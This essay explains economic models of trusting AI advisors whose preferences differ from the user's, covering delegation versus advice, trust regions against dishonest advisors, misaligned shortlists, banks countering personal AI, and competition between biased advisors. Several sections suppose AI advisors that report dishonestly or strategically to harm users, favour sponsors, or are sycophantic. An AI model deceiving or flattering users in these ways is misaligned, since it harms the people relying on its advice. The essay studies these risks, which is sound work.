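In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a user does worse by letting a better-informed AI decide for her, because its preferences differ from hers. A box contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, and the user can open it or leave it. If she decides for herself, she always opens it and gains 2 on average. The AI learns one amount that the box does not contain, which would raise her average gain to about 2.33 if it shared her preferences. But it behaves as if opening the box were worth either 4 more or 3 less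 than it is, so letting it decide gives her only about 1.92.

They also show that a person can rely on an AI for a whole class of decisions while disagreeing with it about some of them. A woman thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. Someone will offer her a bet that pays 1 − *x* if it rains and costs her *x* if it doesn't, but she doesn't yet know *x*. The AI shares her preferences and will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She thinks it is so underconfident that rain is certain if its estimate is 60% and dry weather is certain if its estimate is 40%.

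If *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6, the AI accepts the bet only when it is going to rain, which is ideal for her. For any other *x*, it does what she would have done alone. She therefore never does worse, on average, by letting it decide. But if *x* is 0.9 and the AI puts the chance of rain at 60%, it refuses the bet. She would accept if she knew that estimate, because she would then be sure of rain.

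### What changes when the AI only advises

These results concern delegation, where the AI decides for the woman. She would do better if it told her "60%" and let her decide. When *x* is 0.9, she could accept the bet whenever it was going to rain and gain 0.05 on average, whereas she would gain nothing if the AI acted alone.

A user who understands how her advisor behaves can't do worse on average by listening to it, because she can ignore any recommendation that isn't good enough. She would open the box even when the AI said to leave it, since its contents would still average 0.25, and would gain 2, the same as she does alone. If the patient's advisor had a switching point of 0.5, she could infer from "operate" only that the chance of success averaged 0.75. She would decline the operation and keep her 80, instead of getting 77.5 by delegating the decision.

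Once she understands the advisor, she also knows which recommendations to trust. If A says "decline", the chance of success is below 0.6, so she would certainly want to decline too. Advice deserves more trust when it goes against the advisor's known leaning.

Users who follow advice without thinking about where it came from are in effect letting the advisor decide, so the results for delegation apply more directly to them. They need an advisor that is either well aligned or restricted to questions where its preferences do little harm.

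An advisor's reach also matters, because it can suggest options the user has never heard of. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, a person and an AI have identical beliefs and preferences, but the person can find only three kinds of box while the AI can find five. If each kind is equally likely to turn up, she gains about 0.67 per box by herself and 1.9 through the AI. She would still benefit if the AI charged her a fee of 1, even though their preferences would then differ. Greater reach can also expose her to worse options.

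A user who doesn't know how these factors balance could rely on the AI for some decisions but not others and compare the results. Herrmann and colleagues report that a standard learning algorithm found the better policy this way in preliminary simulations. They add that trial and error is less suitable when mistakes have serious consequences.

### When the advisor may be dishonest

A user may not know whether her advisor is honest. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) model an advisor that has a known chance α of reporting its probabilities truthfully and otherwise may say anything. The user combines the report with her own information and makes the choice herself. She wants the rule that works best for her in the worst case, where a dishonest advisor tries to harm her as much as it can.

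Under the best rule, the person being advised has a "trust region", a set of beliefs she is willing to accept from the advisor. If the belief a report would give her is inside the region, she takes the report at face value. Otherwise, she acts as if the advisor had reported the closest belief on the region's boundary. Two beliefs are close if she would lose little by acting on one when the other is correct.

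For example, suppose the saver can take any position from 0 to 1 on whether the market will rise. Her loss is the squared distance between her position and the result, which is 1 for a rise and 0 for a fall, so her best position equals the probability of a rise. She starts at 0.5, and an honest advisor is equally likely to report any probability from 0 to 1. A formula from Dworczak and Smolin then gives a trust region that extends on each side of 0.5 by

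(1 − √(1 + α − 2α²)) / (2α).

| Chance that the advisor is honest | Reports she takes at face value | Her position after a report of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | None | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0.83 |

If the user always believed extreme reports, a dishonest advisor that expected the market to fall would report a near-certain rise. When the advisor has an 80% chance of being honest, she treats any reported probability above 0.67 as 0.67. The dishonest advisor's best response is to spread its false reports over that range so that the market rises 67% of the time after each report in it, which makes her cautious estimate correct.

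Dworczak and Smolin suggest a similar rule for an AI that estimates the chance of cancer from a scan. Doctors would use moderate estimates as reported but treat near-certain ones as strong evidence that still needs confirmation.

The patient's choice is simpler because she has only two options, and in such cases the best rule is almost always to trust either every report or none. Suppose again that all chances of success are equally likely. Compared with always declining, she would gain 2 points on average from honest reports. A dishonest advisor could persuade her to have every operation she should refuse, and she would then lose 32 points on average. She should listen only if the probability α that the advisor is honest satisfies 2α > 32(1 − α), which means α must be above 94%. If the possible gain and loss were equal, α would only need to be above 50%.

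An advisor can be less reliable and still be useful when there are more options. Suppose one of ten funds is the best and an honest advisor would name it. If the advisor is honest 20% of the time, a saver who follows its advice finds the best fund at least 20% of the time, compared with 10% if she guesses. The advisor's dishonesty can make its advice worthless only if it is honest 10% of the time or less.

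This approach requires users to know α, which they rarely do. It also assumes that a misaligned advisor may be trying to harm the user, whereas a sponsor usually just wants a sale. If the saver knew that her advisor always added 0.1, she would do much better to subtract 0.1 than to treat the advisor as a possible enemy.

### When misalignment helps

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) shows that a difference in preferences can itself help a user who makes mistakes, rather than being only a drawback that the advisor's knowledge might outweigh. A driver named Alice is choosing among three routes. Route 1 is best for her, route 2 is second best and route 3 is worst. When she chooses alone, she picks route 1 in 90% of cases and mistakes route 2 for the best one in the other 10%.

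A navigation app offers Alice a shortlist of two routes. If it ranked the routes as she does, it would list routes 1 and 2, and she would still choose the wrong one 10% of the time. If it instead ranked route 3 above route 2, it would list routes 1 and 3. Alice never confuses those two, so she would always choose route 1.

This works because the app and Alice agree on the best route, and because the route she confuses with it is missing. Song and colleagues prove that if only her favourite option has any value to her, the most helpful ranking puts it first and reverses the order of all the others. Moving her favourite down always hurts her. When several options have value, misalignment is more likely to help if one option is much better than those the advisor misranks, if the misranked options are far apart in her own ranking, and if she is fairly good at recognising what she wants. Misalignment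 tends to hurt people who choose very inaccurately.

A misaligned shortlist can also hurt Alice if she needs her second choice. Suppose the three routes are worth 100, 80 and 20 to her. When route 1 is open, the misaligned shortlist gains her an average of 2 points over the aligned one. When route 1 is closed, it leaves her with a route worth 20 instead of 80. She would be better off with the aligned shortlist if route 1 were closed more than about 3% of the time.

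In this example, "aligned" means only that the app shares Alice's ranking of routes. The app lists her top two without considering how she will choose between them. An advisor that aimed to get her onto the best route and accounted for her mistakes would leave out route 2. The example therefore shows that copying a user's ranking is not always the best way to serve her preferences, not that she needs an advisor with different ones.

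A little randomness can help when one advisor serves many people. Suppose 99% of users want one kind of film and 1% want another. The shortlist with the highest total benefit contains only films for the majority. Song and colleagues point out that occasionally including a film for the minority would help the minority a lot and do the others little harm, because most of the others would see that the film wasn't for them and choose something else.

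### A second opinion that the advisor expects

A client can check an advisor for bias by asking another advisor, but the first advisor may prepare for this. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an institution whose client may also consult a personal AI, such as ChatGPT. The institution can predict the AI's recommendation by asking it the same question, but doesn't know whether the client will consult the AI.

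Suppose the saver's bank wants her to hold 0.5 in stocks, while both she and her personal AI favour 0.4, which is the best share for her. She gives equal weight to her own view, the bank's recommendation and, if she asks for it, the AI's. The bank chooses the recommendation that brings its clients' decisions as close as possible to 0.5 on average.

| Chance that a client consults the AI | Bank's recommendation | Choice without the AI | Choice with the AI |
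|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.50 | – |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 100% | 0.70 | – | 0.50 |

If no client consults an AI, the bank recommends 0.60 to overcome clients' own preference for 0.4. If every client consults one, the bank recommends 0.70, which completely cancels out the AI's advice and makes the second opinion useless even though it is correct.

If half of the clients consult the personal AI, the bank can't suit both groups with one recommendation. Clients who consult the AI benefit, since they end up closer to 0.4. The other clients end up further from 0.4 than they would if nobody used a personal AI, because the bank has exaggerated to counter advice they never received. With these weights, the bank's expected loss is highest when 60% of clients consult the AI.

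The bank exaggerates less when clients who consult the AI trust it so much that the bank's own recommendation hardly affects them. Exaggerating more would then mainly distort the choices of clients who don't consult the AI.

An institution may also have a good reason to counteract an AI. In the model, it can be steering people toward its own interest or toward the truth. If the AI were wrong and the bank wanted what was best for its clients, the same exaggeration would help them. In either case, the model assumes that clients don't correct for the exaggeration. It also assumes that the bank can predict the AI's answer, which would be harder if the client had told the AI things the bank didn't know.

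### Competition between biased advisors

Several advisors whose preferences differ from a user's can, in theory, benefit the user nearly as much as one advisor who shares the user's preferences. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* for cases where some weighted average of the advisors' utility functions, with no negative weights, is close to the user's own after adding a constant if needed.

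The saver meets this condition if one advisor leans towards stocks and another leans away from them. With biases of +0.1 and −0.1, the average of the advisors' losses is

½(*a* − *w* − 0.1)² + ½(*a* − *w* + 0.1)² = (*a* − *w*)² + 0.01,

which is her own loss plus a constant. Biases of +0.1 and −0.3 also work, with weights of ¾ and ¼. If both advisors lean towards stocks, no weights will cancel their biases.

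The paper's main example is a doctor who consults several medical AIs. Each AI prefers effective treatments but also favours drugs made by the company that sponsors it. These companies compete for the same sales, so the biases cancel out if every relevant company has an AI on the market.

In the simplest version of the theory, each company commits to how its advisor will behave. The user then tests all the advisors and relies on the one that is best for her. Suppose the saver is about to follow the advisor with a bias of −0.1, which would lead her to choose *w* − 0.1. The rival advisor's ideal choice is *w* + 0.1, so its loss would be 0.04. By offering to report *w* honestly, the rival can get her to rely on it instead and reduce its loss to 0.01.

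The general proof extends this reasoning. Suppose that in some equilibrium the user does worse than she would with a perfectly aligned advisor. Any company could attract her by offering perfectly aligned advice, but in equilibrium no company gains by doing so. Each company therefore likes the current outcome at least as much as the aligned one. The user's utility is a weighted average of the companies' utilities, so she must also like the current outcome at least as much, which contradicts the assumption. If the average matches her utility only to within ε, she may fall short of the aligned result by up to 2ε.

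*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) studies the case of a single misaligned advisor, where there is no such pressure. The user's benefit then depends entirely on how much information it suits the advisor to reveal.

### Why several opinions may not be enough

The benefit comes from competition between the advisors, and hearing from several of them may achieve nothing without it. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who thinks there is a 2/3 chance that a defendant is guilty. A correct verdict is worth 2 to her and a wrong one is worth 1. The prosecutor gets the judge's payoff if she convicts and nothing if she acquits, while the defence lawyer gets it only if she acquits. Their payoffs therefore add up to hers, as the theory requires.

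Suppose each lawyer acts as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer says "innocent" whenever the defendant is innocent and half the time when he is guilty. After hearing "innocent", the judge thinks guilt and innocence are equally likely and, in this example, acquits when the odds are even. Her average payoff is 5/3, compared with 2 if she knew the truth. She would also get 5/3 by convicting everyone without listening to either lawyer.

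The theory has other assumptions that may fail for real AI advisors:

- The biases have to cancel. Sycophancy is common to all the models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested, and competition between models that share a bias can't remove it.
- Companies have to care about what the user decides. A company that earns money from her attention may instead compete to please her.
- The user has to recognise which advisor serves her best, but people often misjudge how closely an AI's preferences match their own.
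- Companies have to commit to their advisors' behaviour. An operator can rewrite its system prompt at any time, which makes its promises closer to cheap talk.

To test whether different biases could cancel out, Collina and colleagues gave one language model 100 versions of the same prompt. The best weighted average of the versions had about 52% less error than the best single version for ratings of moral scenarios, and 71% to 75% less for film ratings, depending on the limits on the weights. But a simple average of the film ratings was worse than the best single version, so a user who asks several chatbots and averages their answers may not benefit. All the versions came from one model, so this is weak evidence about rival companies. In a more realistic test with nine language models and answers from real opinion surveys, weighted combinations still matched individual people better than any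 single model did.

Competition can also fail when companies have to treat all their users alike. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, give an example with two companies and two users. The first company gains a little if the first user learns the truth and gains more if the second stays uninformed. For the second company, the users are reversed. If each company has to give both users the same advice, it can't inform one without informing the other, and there is an equilibrium in which neither company reveals anything.

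If the companies can advise each user separately, competition gives both users the information they need. Personalisation helps here because a rival can always make a user a better offer. When there is only one advisor, it can use its knowledge of each user to exploit her.
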